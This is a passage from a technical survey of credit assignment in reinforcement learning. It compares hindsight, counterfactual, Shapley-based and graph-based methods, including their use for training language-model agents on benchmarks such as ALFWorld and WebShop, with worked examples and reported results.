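COCOA's update uses REINFORCE for the reward that arrives at the same step as the action. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, showed that this term can dominate the noise even if the classifier is perfect. Their alternative, Reward Hindsight Credit Assignment (R-HCA), applies the hindsight ratio to immediate rewards as well. The update is the sum over all steps t of

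Σₐ ∇π(a | Sₜ) · Σₖ (h(a | Sₜ, Rₜ₊ₖ) / π(a | Sₜ)) · γᵏ · Rₜ₊ₖ

where k now starts at 0. Leaving out the "minus 1" makes no difference, because the gradients of the action probabilities add up to 0.

If the reward in the access example arrives together with the note instead of one step later, COCOA gives the note a credit of 1 after every success, as REINFORCE does. In R-HCA, the hindsight ratio is 1 for both writing the note and leaving it out, so the two terms cancel and the note's probability doesn't change.

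Ramesh and colleagues prove that R-HCA's variance is never higher than COCOA's in one-step tasks and in tasks where only the final step brings a reward. The proof again relies on averaging, since R-HCA's update is the average of COCOA's over the actions that could have led to the observed reward. They illustrate the result with a choice between two actions whose rewards average −0.5 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 5. From 1,000 samples with a policy that chose each action half the time, the variance was 5.99 for COCOA and 0.11 for R-HCA. With a policy that chose the better action 90% of the time, it was 2.17 for COCOA and 0.01 for R-HCA.

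The guarantee does not hold for all tasks. Ramesh and colleagues construct an example in which the first action always earns 1 and a later reward is −5 or −15. COCOA's variance is lower there, at 36.22 compared with 44.44 for R-HCA. The immediate reward pushes the policy towards the action taken and the later penalty pushes it away, so in COCOA the two effects partly cancel, as they would with a crude baseline.

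The main demonstration is the Umbrella task, which resembles deciding in the morning whether to carry an umbrella. The first of 50 actions should match a signal the agent sees at the start, and no later action matters. A correct first action gives a reward of 0.02 at the end, and a wrong one gives −0.02. Every step before the last gives a random reward of −0.08 or 0.12. With exact hindsight probabilities, COCOA learned much more slowly than R-HCA because it applied REINFORCE to random rewards at every step. With learned probabilities, R-HCA was still the fastest, followed by COCOA-reward. The standard actor-critic method A2C, run with λ at 0, 0.8 and 1, was slower than both, and the state-based hindsight method did no better than A2C.

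### Where actor-critic methods remain better

To find when hindsight helps, Ramesh and colleagues designed a game called Planned Catch that let them vary the delay and the noise separately. A fruit falls down a grid 40 rows high and 5 columns wide, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom. The paddle freezes after the first L steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a catch and −1 for a miss, and a random reward of +κ or −κ at every earlier step. They used six values of L between 4 and 40 and measured performance without the random rewards.

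| Random reward per step | Paddle freezes after 4 steps | Paddle moves until the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | R-HCA does well, A2C fails almost entirely | A2C is competitive with R-HCA |
| 0.5 | A2C was the strongest at nearly every value of L | A2C was the strongest at nearly every value of L |

COCOA-reward trailed R-HCA at most settings in the noisy condition. R-HCA's performance changed little with delay or noise, which helped it in the hard cases but meant it gained little when the task became easier. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that reward-based hindsight is most valuable when a long delay and noisy intermediate rewards occur together. They tuned all methods, including A2C, in the noisy condition and reused those settings in the quieter one, so A2C's lead there did not come from extra tuning.

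A software task with a single pass-or-fail reward has the long delay but no random rewards along the way. On this evidence, an actor-critic method might be the better choice for it if the agent can learn accurate values. Learning them is much harder for a language model, whose states are long texts, than for an agent on a small grid.

A2C also did best on two standard benchmarks where useful feedback closely follows each action. In CartPole, A2C and both reward-based methods came close to the best possible score, with A2C slightly faster. The state-based method was much slower. In Lunar Lander, all the hindsight methods fell far behind A2C. The state-based method learned faster than the reward-based ones at first but levelled off at a similar score. Each reward combines speed, tilt and leg contact into one number, and Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the classifier cannot identify the responsible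 action from that number. They propose a hybrid that would use hindsight only at steps where it is likely to help and a value function elsewhere, but they have not yet built one.

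## How can the effect of an action be separated from luck?

In the access example, an agent with write access still fails one time in five, and neither the request nor the note affects those failures. A credit rule that separated the action's effect from this luck would not need many episodes to average the luck out.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, illustrate the distinction with a lottery. Two people pick their own ticket numbers, and one of them wins. The winner's choice of numbers led to the prize, but any other numbers would have had the same chance of winning, so the choice deserves no credit.

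### Treating the environment as a second player

Pan and Schölkopf imagine a second player called nature. At each step the agent picks an action, and then nature picks the next state with fixed probabilities. Nature therefore has an advantage function of its own:

B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s, a]

This is the value of the state that nature picked minus the average value of the states it could have picked. With A for the agent's advantage, the return of any episode is

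G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ · (A(sₜ, aₜ) + γ · B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁))

The first term is the return the agent could expect at the start, the A terms are skill, and the B terms are luck. The formula is exact because A + γB at each step equals the TD error computed from correct values, and the values of later states cancel when we add up the discounted TD errors.

If an agent in the access example gets access, writes the note and succeeds, the return splits as 1 = 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2, where the last three terms belong to the request, the note and luck. RUDDER gives the same numbers, but its last term is the correction instead of luck.

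The two methods differ when luck affects the middle of an episode. If the maintainer grants only half of all requests, the starting value is 0.5 and a request has an advantage of 0.1. The return of 1 from a successful episode with access then splits into 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2, where the first 0.2 is the luck of getting the permission. RUDDER adds that 0.2 to the reward of the next step, in which the agent decides about the note. Pan and Schölkopf's split credits it to neither action.

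Pan and Schölkopf estimate the three parts by fitting V, A and B to the observed returns by least squares, under two conditions. The advantages must average zero over the policy's choices in every state, and the luck terms must average zero over the possible next states after every action. They prove that the true functions solve this problem, and are its only solution if the data cover every possible transition. The episodes may come from any policy, including older versions of the agent.

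The advantages of the agent's choices in a state must average to zero. If the agent always writes a note after gaining access, and the state includes the permission, then writing the note is its only choice in that state and must have an advantage of zero. Hindsight credit assignment also gives the note 0 in this case.

The condition on luck is harder to impose, because it requires the probabilities of all the next states. Pan and Schölkopf approximate them with a generative model that sorts transitions into a small set of codes, each representing a possible random outcome. They tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 20 random seeds and 10 million frames per agent. In the games with random events, the full method did best, followed by a version without the luck term and then a version with neither correction. In the deterministic games, the luck term made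 no difference, as the theory predicts. The generative model adds computation and settings to tune.

### A baseline that can see the future

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to remove luck from the credit an action gets without modeling the environment. In its example, Alice is learning to play soccer and joins a game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and they win. REINFORCE would make all of Alice's moves more probable. An ordinary baseline would not prevent this, because before the game Alice could only assume that Megan was average and that they would win half the time. If the baseline includes Megan's skill, which Alice knows after the game, it is close to a win, and Alice's moves get a credit close to 0.

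In counterfactual credit assignment (CCA), the credit of an action is

Gₜ − V(sₜ, Φₜ)

where Φₜ is a summary of the whole episode, including what happened after the action. Such a baseline usually biases the update, because later events may depend on the action. Mesnard and colleagues prove that it does not if, given the state, Φ carries no information about which action the agent took. Among episodes with the same state and the same Φ, the agent then still takes each action with its usual probability. The baseline is one fixed number within that group, so it drops out of the average update for the same reason as an ordinary baseline. V(s, Φ) also predicts the return at least as well as V(s), because it uses more information, so the average squared credit cannot be larger.

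The access example shows why independence matters. Suppose Φ is the result of the episode. The baseline then equals the return, so every action gets a credit of 0. That is correct for the note, because an agent with access succeeds equally often with or without one, so the result carries no information about the note. It is wrong for the request, because a success makes it more likely that the agent asked. The request should get 0.2 on average. Mesnard and colleagues compare this failure to learned helplessness, since the agent attributes every outcome to chance.

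A valid summary for the request has to describe circumstances that the request didn't change. Suppose there are three kinds of task, and remarks later in the transcript reveal which kind the agent had:

| Kind of task | Share of episodes | Return with access | Return without access | Baseline | Credit for requesting | Credit for not requesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague would make the change anyway | 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
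| Only an agent with access can succeed | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| The change fails in any case | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall success rates are still 0.8 and 0.4, and the request's credit averages 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Its standard deviation is about 0.24, compared with 0.4 for REINFORCE. If the transcript contained no such remarks, the summary could not be built and the noise would remain.

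Mesnard and colleagues also give a more general formula for summaries Φ that carry information about the action. It multiplies the baseline by π/h, where h is the probability of the action given the state and Φ. If Φ is the return G, the baseline is also G, and the credit becomes (1 − π/h) · G, which is the return-conditional form of hindsight credit assignment. Dividing by a learned probability made that form unstable. CCA avoids the division by keeping the ratio at 1.

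### Learning what counts as luck

The agent has to learn which information is safe to use. In CCA, a network computes Φ from the whole episode and is trained with two competing goals. Φ should help predict the return, but a classifier given Φ should not predict the action any better than the policy's own probabilities do.

Mesnard and colleagues first tested CCA on a one-step task in which the agent should choose the number that matches a signal. The reward contains random noise, and afterwards the agent sees a vector that mixes the signal, its action and the noise. As the noise grew, the ordinary policy gradient got much worse, while CCA was largely unaffected. CCA also lost some performance when there was very little noise, because Φ still contained traces of the action, so CCA attributed part of the action's effect to chance. Performance fell sharply when the researchers weakened the independence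 goal. This misattribution is a bias, so unlike the noise in REINFORCE, it doesn't average out over more episodes.

The version of Key-to-Door used to test CCA has ten apples and gives a reward of 1 for opening the door. In the easier setting, every apple is worth 1. An actor-critic agent solved this task and CCA did equally well, while both forms of hindsight credit assignment struggled. In the harder setting, the apples are worth either 1 or 10 each, and the value changes randomly from episode to episode. There, CCA learned to open the door more reliably than both hindsight methods and the actor-critic agent, which needed about 3 billion steps to reach the door in 80% of episodes.

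The last test mixed up to six tasks in one episode of 140 steps. The agent had to choose one of two colored boxes in one room and learned whether it was right only in a later room, after working on other tasks. CCA solved all the tasks within 500 million steps, while the actor-critic agent learned only those with large rewards, even after 2 billion. In both experiments, a useful Φ contains the rewards that the current decision didn't affect, so the baseline removes them. In a task with one pass-or-fail reward, Φ would have to contain the causes of that one result.

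### Luck as a rank

Mesnard and colleagues proposed Quantile Credit Assignment in 2023. According to *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, the method measures luck by how high a return ranks among all the returns the action could have produced. An action's credit is its return at that rank minus the average return at the same rank across the policy's choices.

Suppose an agent scores between 50 and 100 if it requests access and between 20 and 70 if it doesn't, with all scores in each range equally likely. It requests access and scores 90, which is better than 80% of the scores it could have had after requesting. Without the request, the score at the same rank would be 60. If the policy requests access half the time, the average of the two scores is 75, so the request gets a credit of 90 − 75 = 15. The credit is 15 at every other rank too, so it equals the request's advantage, with no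 noise from luck.

The rank contains no information about the action, since every action leads to a result in the top 20% of its own range 20% of the time. The method therefore meets CCA's independence condition without an extra training goal, provided the estimated ranges are correct.

A pass-or-fail reward makes the rank ambiguous. An agent with access succeeds at every rank above 20%, and an agent without it succeeds only above 60%. After a success with access, the request made the difference only if the rank was between 20% and 60%. Averaging over the possible ranks gives the request a credit of 0.25, the same as return-conditional hindsight credit. If the method assigned every success the top rank, the request would get 0 credit for any success.

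Comparing equal ranks also assumes luck that favors one action favors the others. In a bet on a coin toss, heads and tails have the same range of returns, so the method compares a win on heads with a win on tails, although tails would have lost. This doesn't harm learning, since neither bet has an advantage, but it means the comparison isn't necessarily with what would have happened in that episode.

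### Replaying an episode with the same luck

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim rerun the episode with some actions changed and the luck held fixed, then compare the returns. COCOA instead averages over the luck.

These methods start from a structural causal model, in which every variable is a fixed function of its causes and a noise term. For example, the next state is a function of the current state, the action and the noise at that step. Given all the noise terms, each choice of actions determines the whole episode and therefore its return.

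Different causal models can produce the same probabilities. In the access example, we could draw one random number between 0 and 1 per episode and count it as a success if the number is below 0.8 with access or below 0.4 without. An agent that succeeded without access would then certainly have succeeded with it. If we instead drew separate numbers for the two cases, the same agent would have had only an 80% chance with access. Both models give the same success rates, and no experiment can tell them apart, because the same episode can't happen both with and without access.

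Li and colleagues choose the second kind of model, in which the noise after one combination of state and action is independent of the noise after any other. Every Markov decision process can be represented this way. Under this model, if the agent is in the same state at a given step of the replay as in the original episode, and takes the same action, it gets the same next state and reward. Otherwise, the simulator draws new ones.

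The next step is to replace the actions at a chosen set of steps with draws from a baseline policy. At the other steps, the agent repeats its original action as long as the replay's state matches the original one, and follows its current policy once the replay has left the original path. The contribution of the set of replaced actions is the original return minus the replay's return.

### Why one action at a time is not enough

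Suppose an agent succeeds if and only if it has at least one of two permissions, and it always requests both. The baseline policy requests neither. If we replace only the first request with the baseline's action, the agent still gets the second permission and succeeds, so the first request appears to have contributed nothing. The same is true of the second. But if we replace both, the agent fails, so together they contributed the whole reward of 1.

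Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory, resolve this by replacing the actions one at a time in every possible order. An action's credit is the average drop in the return when we replace it. With two requests there are two orders. In one, we replace the first request while the second is still in place, and the return doesn't change. In the other, we replace the first request after the second, and the return drops from 1 to 0. The first request's credit is therefore 0.5, and by symmetry the second request also gets 0.5.

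For an episode of T steps, the formula for the credit of step t is

φₜ = Σ over sets Z without t of [ |Z|! · (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] · [ f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z) ]

where f(Z) is the contribution of the set Z, |Z| is its size, and the factor in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the steps in Z come before t. The credits of all steps add up to the original return minus the return of a replay with every action replaced.

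### The note's credit depends on the causal model

For the access example, we use the agent's own policy as the baseline, as Li and colleagues do in training. The original episode has a request and a note and ends in success, and the verdict arrives one step after the note. The table gives the average return of the replays under two descriptions of the state at that last step:

| Actions replaced | State contains only the permission | State contains the permission and the note |
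|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Request | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Note | 1 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.65 |

When we replace the request, the new draw is another request half of the time, and the replay succeeds again. Otherwise the agent has no access and succeeds with probability 0.4, so the average is 0.7. When we replace the note, the result depends on how the state is described. If the state contains only the permission, leaving out the note leads to the same state, and the replay keeps the successful verdict. If the state also contains the note, leaving it out leads to a different state, so the simulator draws a new verdict, which is a success 80% of the time. The average is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

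In the first case, the credits are 0.3 for the request and 0 for the note. In the second, the request gets 0.275, the average of 0.3 and 0.25, and the note gets 0.075, the average of 0.1 and 0.05. The note still has no effect on the chance of success, but it gets credit because changing it redraws the luck, and the original luck was good.

After a failure with access and a note, the same calculation gives the note −0.3 if it is part of the state. The following table compares the credits for such an agent with those of two earlier methods:

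| Credit rule | Request, after success | Request, after failure | Note, after success | Note, after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from correct values | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Return-conditional hindsight | +0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley, note not in the state | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley, note in the state | +0.275 | −0.1 | +0.075 | −0.3 |

An agent with access succeeds four times as often as it fails, so every rule gives the request an average credit of 0.2 and the note 0. The Shapley credits vary more between episodes than the exact advantage does, because they describe what the action did in this episode and not what it does in general. They are useful for learning when accurate values are unavailable. If the state is a language-model agent's whole transcript, the last row always applies, because any changed action stays in the transcript and the simulator therefore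 redraws all later chance events.

### Four criteria for causal credit

Li and colleagues set out four criteria that credit should meet. Causal admissibility gives no credit to an action that didn't cause the outcome, and causal power gives some credit to one that did. Causal normality takes into account the baseline, which is what the agent would otherwise have done. Of two actions with equal effects, the one that replaces a more probable alternative gets more credit, so an action the agent would have taken anyway gets less. When the baselines are the same, causal effect scaling gives more credit to the action with the larger effect.

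They prove that Shapley credits meet all four. The proof of admissibility relies on a standard property of Shapley values: an action gets 0 credit if replacing it never changes the return, whatever else we replace. Whether this condition holds depends on the causal model. When the note is part of the state and the noise is redrawn, replacing the note can change the return in an individual episode, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the note.

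Their appendix also grades earlier methods and finds that none meets all four criteria. Quantile Credit Assignment meets three of them with exact quantiles but only one, admissibility, with learned quantiles. RUDDER does not fully meet any. The grades are not an independent test, because the criteria and these Shapley credits both come from the same earlier work on causal explanation by Lee, Bareinboim and a colleague.

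### Does the best policy stay the same?

Li and colleagues use the credits as new rewards and claim that this preserves the optimal policy. Their proof starts from the fact that an episode's credits add up to Y − Y¹, where Y is the original return and Y¹ is the return of a replay in which every action is drawn again. The new draws carry no information about the agent's original action, so Y¹ behaves like a baseline and does not affect the average update.

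This argument requires the baseline policy to stay fixed while we look for a better policy. If the baseline is always the agent's current policy, Y and Y¹ have the same average. The credits then add up to 0 on average for every policy, so we can't use their sum to compare policies.

The argument also covers only the sum of the credits, applied to every action in the episode, so it doesn't support the paper's result, which pairs each action with its own credit. Suppose an agent requests each of two permissions with probability 0.5, decides on the second after seeing whether it has the first, and succeeds if it has either. If it doesn't have the first, requesting the second raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 1, an advantage of 0.5. The Shapley credit of that request is only 0.375, because part of its effect appears in the credit of the first decision. An update based on each action's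 own credit would still point in the right direction at this step, but would be three quarters of the correct size.

### What the replays cost

An exact calculation would have to consider every set of steps, and an episode of 100 steps has about 10³⁰ of them. Li and colleagues therefore sample M sets per episode. They use each replay to update the credits of all steps at once, so an episode needs M additional rollouts instead of M for every step. The sampling favors very small and very large sets, which have the greatest weight in the Shapley formula. A learned value function can also replace the later part of a replay, which reduces noise but adds bias if the values are wrong.

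A few replays may be enough if they share the same luck. Li and colleagues give the example of a single decision where the return is 100 times a coin flip, plus 1 if the agent chooses the better action. The coin makes ordinary returns vary by 100, but the difference between the two actions under the same flip is always 1. Under their replay rule, however, a different action leads to a new flip, so the difference becomes as noisy as the returns. The rule does preserve luck that the changed action cannot affect, such as a random reward earlier in the episode or one after the replay has returned to its original path.

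### The 2026 comparison

Li and colleagues built the credits into PPO to make φ-PPO, which also uses prioritized trajectory replay to train more often on the parts of stored episodes with large credits. They compared it with PPO, REINFORCE and eight credit methods: both forms of hindsight credit assignment, H-DICE, CCA, COCOA, Quantile Credit Assignment, RUDDER and Synthetic Returns. They counted a run as a success if the agent chose the best action with a probability above 0.9 at every step that mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

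In SkillLuck, an episode has 100 steps, and the first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip at the second step determines whether the agent gets a similar reward, and its later actions have no effect. The best policy takes the skill branch and then the right last action. Li and colleagues ran 50 seeds for each condition and used one replay per episode.

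Without added noise, several of the older methods matched or beat φ-PPO, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the error from using a single replay. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. Over 100 steps this gives the return a standard deviation of almost 30, while the two branches differ by about 0.5 under the best last action. With this noise, φ-PPO beat all the other methods, and both PPO and REINFORCE failed. φ-PPO needed at most a quarter as many episodes, but each episode took twice as many environment steps because of the replay.

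The luck branch gives its reward before the last action, so changing that action can't trigger a new coin flip. If the reward came with the last action, the replay rule would redraw it, and the last action would get some credit after a lucky win, as the note does in the access example.

Combinatorial Lock tests how well methods handle delay rather than noise. At each of T steps, the agent can continue or take a shortcut that ends the episode with about half the reward given at the end of the chain. Li and colleagues tried chains of 5 to 25 steps, with 20 seeds for each length. An agent that chose at random would complete a 25-step chain about once in 34 million episodes, so they gave every method one successful episode at the start to test whether it could learn from a success without having to find one.

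Only the full φ-PPO kept working beyond 10 steps, and all the other methods had collapsed by 15. It needed about as many episodes for long chains as for short ones, though its success rate fell on the longest chains because a replay with random changes almost never completes a long chain. Both parts were necessary. Without prioritized replay, failures overwhelmed the one successful episode, and PPO with prioritized replay also failed. But with 16 replays per episode, each episode required 17 times as many steps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that φ-PPO's advantage was in the number of episodes, not in total simulation.

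Their appendix adds a simpler test, similar to a longer version of the access example. Only the first of 100 actions affects the final reward, and every reward contains noise with a standard deviation of 10. Over 1,000 runs, φ-PPO always succeeded, while REINFORCE succeeded in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. This test did not include the eight credit methods.

### Credit for the key

Li and colleagues used DoorKey to examine the credits themselves rather than how fast an agent learns from them. In this small grid world, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes at least 13 steps. The researchers calculated the credits for one optimal episode from 4,096 sampled sets and two baseline policies.

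When the baseline acts at random, nearly every step gets similar credit, because each is necessary and a random agent would probably get it wrong. The credit shrinks after the agent opens the door, since a random agent near the goal sometimes reaches it by chance. The second baseline walks towards the goal by the shortest path, ignoring walls. It would take the correct steps after the door anyway, so these get almost no credit. The agent gets equal credit for picking up the key, opening the door and each step in the first room that the baseline would get wrong.

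Picking up the key therefore gets a larger share with the second baseline, although the episode is the same. With either baseline, it gets about as much as opening the door five steps later, even though it earns no immediate reward. With a third baseline that always picked up the key, it would get little or nothing. The advantage also depends on what the agent usually does, but here we can choose what to compare the action with.

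### Limits of the method

Replays need a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so they are not possible in every environment. Replaying a language-model agent's episodes raises further problems, which a later section covers. The competing methods learn from ordinary episodes and don't need such a simulator. Replays can also require many samples when the discount factor is close to 1.

The appendix lists the assumption of independent noise as another limit. Suppose the same strict reviewer judges two requests in one episode, and the state doesn't record how strict the reviewer is. The two verdicts then share a hidden cause, so a replay that redraws the second verdict in effect replaces the reviewer. Part of the credit or blame that belongs to the reviewer then goes to whatever action the replay changed.

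All the tests so far use environments with few states. Li and colleagues leave tests on Atari games and simulated robots to future work, along with guarantees for limited numbers of samples.

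## How are these methods used to train language-model agents?

Unlike in these small test environments, a language-model agent's action is a whole message, often several hundred tokens of written reasoning that end in a tool call. There are far too many possible messages to list, so the older methods' classifier can't output a hindsight probability for each one. COCOA's update includes actions the agent did not take, which is also impossible here. A language model can, however, calculate the probability of an existing message, because it assigns a probability to each token.

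Learned value functions also have practical drawbacks. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* explains that a value model about as large as the agent's own model uses a lot of memory, trains unstably and gives biased estimates in long tasks with a single final reward. The paper's own results are more mixed. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text simulator, PPO with a value model succeeded in 54.4% of episodes with a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, compared with 72.8% for GRPO, which has no value model. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, PPO succeeded in 80.4% of episodes and GRPO in 77.6%.

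### Comparing whole attempts

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, usually eight in the experiments below, and gives every token in attempt i the credit

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is the attempt's return, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns in the group. This is REINFORCE with the group's average as the baseline, rescaled. If six out of ten attempts at the access example succeed, μ is 0.6 and σ is 0.49, so every action in a successful attempt gets +0.82 and every action in a failed one gets −1.22, including the note.

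GRPO also provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group ends the same way. Before training, the model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeds in 4.1% of ALFWorld episodes. At that rate, if all tasks were equally hard, all eight attempts in a group would fail about 72% of the time.

An earlier refinement, GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization), also compares actions that different attempts took in the same state. It discounts each attempt's final reward by the number of steps remaining, then subtracts the average for that state. GiGPO is the main alternative to HCAPO, RELACE, GraphHCA and TriGRPO, four methods from 2026 that use hindsight. All four keep GRPO's comparison of whole attempts and add more specific credit.

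Researchers tested all four on ALFWorld, where an episode can last up to 50 steps, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They also tested three on WebShop, where the agent has 15 steps to find and buy a product that fits a description. Both benchmarks reward progress only at the end of an episode.

### Scoring an action with the outcome in the prompt

HCAPO (hindsight credit assignment policy optimization), the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, gets its hindsight probabilities from the agent's own model. After an episode, it adds the final state to the prompt for each step and has the model score the action that the agent took there. The score is

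S(a) = exp( (1/(τL)) · Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | earlier tokens, state, final state) )

where y₁ to y_L are the action's tokens. Dividing by the length L makes short and long actions comparable, and τ = 5 reduces the differences between scores. The action's weight is its score divided by the average score in the episode, restricted to between 0.8 and 1.2. HCAPO multiplies the discounted return by this weight, standardizes the result across the group and adds it to GRPO's credit. In successful attempts it sets negative values of this extra term to 0.

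The exact method would divide by the action's ordinary probability under the policy. The paper justifies its substitute by noting that this probability equals the average of the action's hindsight probabilities over all possible outcomes. But HCAPO averages over the episode's other actions, under a single outcome, so an action that the agent nearly always takes gets a high weight just because it is predictable.

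*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) corrects this. It scores each action twice, once with the outcome in the prompt and once with the ordinary prompt, and divides the first score by the second. It then divides this ratio by its average over the episode and restricts the result to the same range as in HCAPO.

The access example shows the difference if the agent writes its note in 95% of episodes. For simplicity, suppose that τ is 1 and that the scores equal the true probabilities. These are the weights after a successful episode with both a request and a note:

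| Action | Policy probability | Hindsight probability | Exact ratio | HCAPO weight | RELACE weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests access | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.82 | 1.14 |
| Writes the note | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.18 | 0.86 |

HCAPO gives the habit more weight than the useful acquisition. With τ = 5 the weights are closer, but the habit still has the higher one, at 1.04 against 0.96. RELACE orders them correctly, although the note's weight of 0.86 is below the neutral value of 1 only because the request was in the same episode.

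The second score also appeared to help in training. On WebShop, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO succeeded in 73.83% of episodes, a version that used only the hindsight score in 75.78%, and the full RELACE method in 79.43%. RELACE's standard deviation across runs was 2.74 points, so its 3.65-point gain over the hindsight-only version is suggestive at best.

Both methods also apply the hindsight ratio to the wrong returns. In the formula of Harutyunyan and colleagues, the ratio multiplies the returns of all episodes from a state, whatever the agent did there. HCAPO and RELACE apply it only to episodes in which the agent took the action, whose returns already reflect that action's effect. Even with an exact ratio, the weighted returns for an action would average Q²/V instead of Q. This gives 1.07 instead of 0.8 for requesting access and 0.27 instead of 0.4 for not requesting it, so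 the gap is twice as large as it should be. The note is unaffected because its ratio is 1. Chakrabarti and Indurthi acknowledge that the original identity does not make their estimator unbiased.

### Reaching an outcome and aiming for it

The scores may differ from true hindsight probabilities because they depend on how the model responds to a prompt. RELACE's prompt removes the original task and tells the model to reach the episode's exact final observation. The score therefore measures how likely the model would be to take the action if it were aiming for that observation, whereas the hindsight distribution includes episodes in which the model reached it without aiming for it.

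Telling a language model which outcome to aim for can raise the probability of actions that don't contribute to that outcome. For example, if a model has learned from its training text that good engineers write progress notes, telling it to aim for an accepted change may make a note more likely, whether or not notes ever helped in this environment. Zhang's survey cautions that outcome-conditioned scores depend on the model and do not by themselves separate luck from contribution.

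Measurements in *RELACE* show how far the scores are from true probabilities. If the scores were exact, the agent's own actions would be, on average, at least as probable given the outcome as without it, because an outcome can only add information about what the agent did. But during the first 50 training steps on WebShop, the average score was 0.921 with the ordinary prompt and 0.279 with the outcome in the prompt. The hindsight score rose to 0.785 by the end of training but was still lower than the ordinary one. The unfamiliar instruction is a likely cause, and *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also acknowledges that hindsight prompts differ from those on which the model normally acts. Dividing by the episode's average corrects for a drop that affects every action equally, but not for one that affects some actions more than others.

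Both methods condition on the end of the episode rather than the whole later transcript, which would reveal every action. The end may still reveal some actions. In an example from *RELACE*, the last WebShop page before the purchase lists the fit, color and size that the agent clicked. If the final page also lists them, conditioning on it makes those clicks likely, even clicks on options the customer never asked for.

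Elapsed time also affects credit through discounting. HCAPO discounts by 0.95 per step, so being eight steps further from the end reduces an action's credit by more than the largest possible difference between two hindsight weights. RELACE discounts by 0.6 per step. It compares only actions from similar states, but before smoothing, an action from a successful attempt that finished one step sooner always gets more credit than one from a slower successful attempt, whatever the hindsight weights. Chakrabarti and Indurthi ran GiGPO with a discount of 0.95, so some of RELACE's lead over GiGPO could come from its stronger preference for short episodes.

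RELACE's comparison also depends on which states it treats as the same. It groups observations whose text is at least 95% similar, because exact matches are rare. This could group two long repository pages that differ only in whether the agent has write access, so an agent with access would share a baseline with one without it.

### Success probabilities from merged attempts

*GraphHCA* avoids prompts altogether by using the identity that the hindsight ratio for a pass-or-fail outcome is Q divided by V. If the environment responds to each action in only one way, Q is simply the success probability of the next state. With Φ(s) for the probability of success from state s,

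h(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = Φ(s′) / Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that the action leads to. The credit is the logarithm of this ratio, log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s). In the access example, requesting access gets log(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 and not requesting it gets log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. The note gets 0 because it doesn't change the probability of success.

To estimate Φ, the method merges identical states from a group of eight attempts into a graph. It sets Φ to 1 for successful endings and 0 for failed ones, and calculates the rest from

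Φ(s) = 0.95 · Σₐ q(a | s) · Φ(s′)

where q(a | s) is the share of visits to s in which the agent took a. The factor 0.95 lowers the value of longer routes, which merging would otherwise treat as equal to shorter ones. It also guarantees a single solution when the agent walks in circles. Finally, the method standardizes the credits of all transitions that leave the same state, multiplies them by a weight of 1, and adds GRPO's credit. A state that only one attempt visited gives no step credit.

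The formula is exact only when the environment is deterministic and the chance of success depends on the current state alone. If the maintainer grants half of all requests, the starting value is 0.5 and making a request is worth 0.6. A granted request gets a credit of log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, while a refused one gets log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22, the same as not asking. The credit therefore mixes the effect of the action with the luck of the response. Pan and Schölkopf separate the two. This problem is rare in household simulators and puzzle games, but would often arise for an agent that works with people or live websites.

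Standardizing also removes information about the size of differences. Suppose four of the eight attempts have access, two of these write a note, and the state includes the note. If both attempts with a note succeed and only one of the other two does, the estimated success probabilities are 1 and 0.5 before discounting, and writing the note gets a step credit of about +1. The request also gets about +1 if attempts with access did better, because standardizing two equally common choices keeps only their order. If the true success rate is 0.8 for both pairs, their results still differ by chance about 49% of the time. These errors cancel over many groups, but each time one occurs, the note is rewarded or punished as strongly as the request.

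A variant of the method that rated each state by its best continuation, instead of the average, lowered ALFWorld success from 95.7% to 90.1%. Under that rule, one lucky success without access would make the state without access look as good as the state with it, provided both were equally far from the end. Averaging preserves the difference between 0.8 and 0.4.

Building the graph and computing the step credits took only 0.138 seconds per training iteration, or 0.062% of the total. *GraphHCA* reports that HCAPO's credit step took about 10 seconds. HCAPO's hindsight pass takes 8.3% of its reported training time, and RELACE's scoring takes 8.0%, or 6.85 seconds out of 86.

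### Branching from a successful attempt

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, use hindsight to decide which actions to try. Their method, TriGRPO (triple group relative policy optimization), stores the actions of successful attempts at a task. When another attempt reaches a state that a successful one passed through and is about to act differently, the method copies the situation. One copy continues as before, while in the other the method inserts the successful attempt's action and the agent continues from there.

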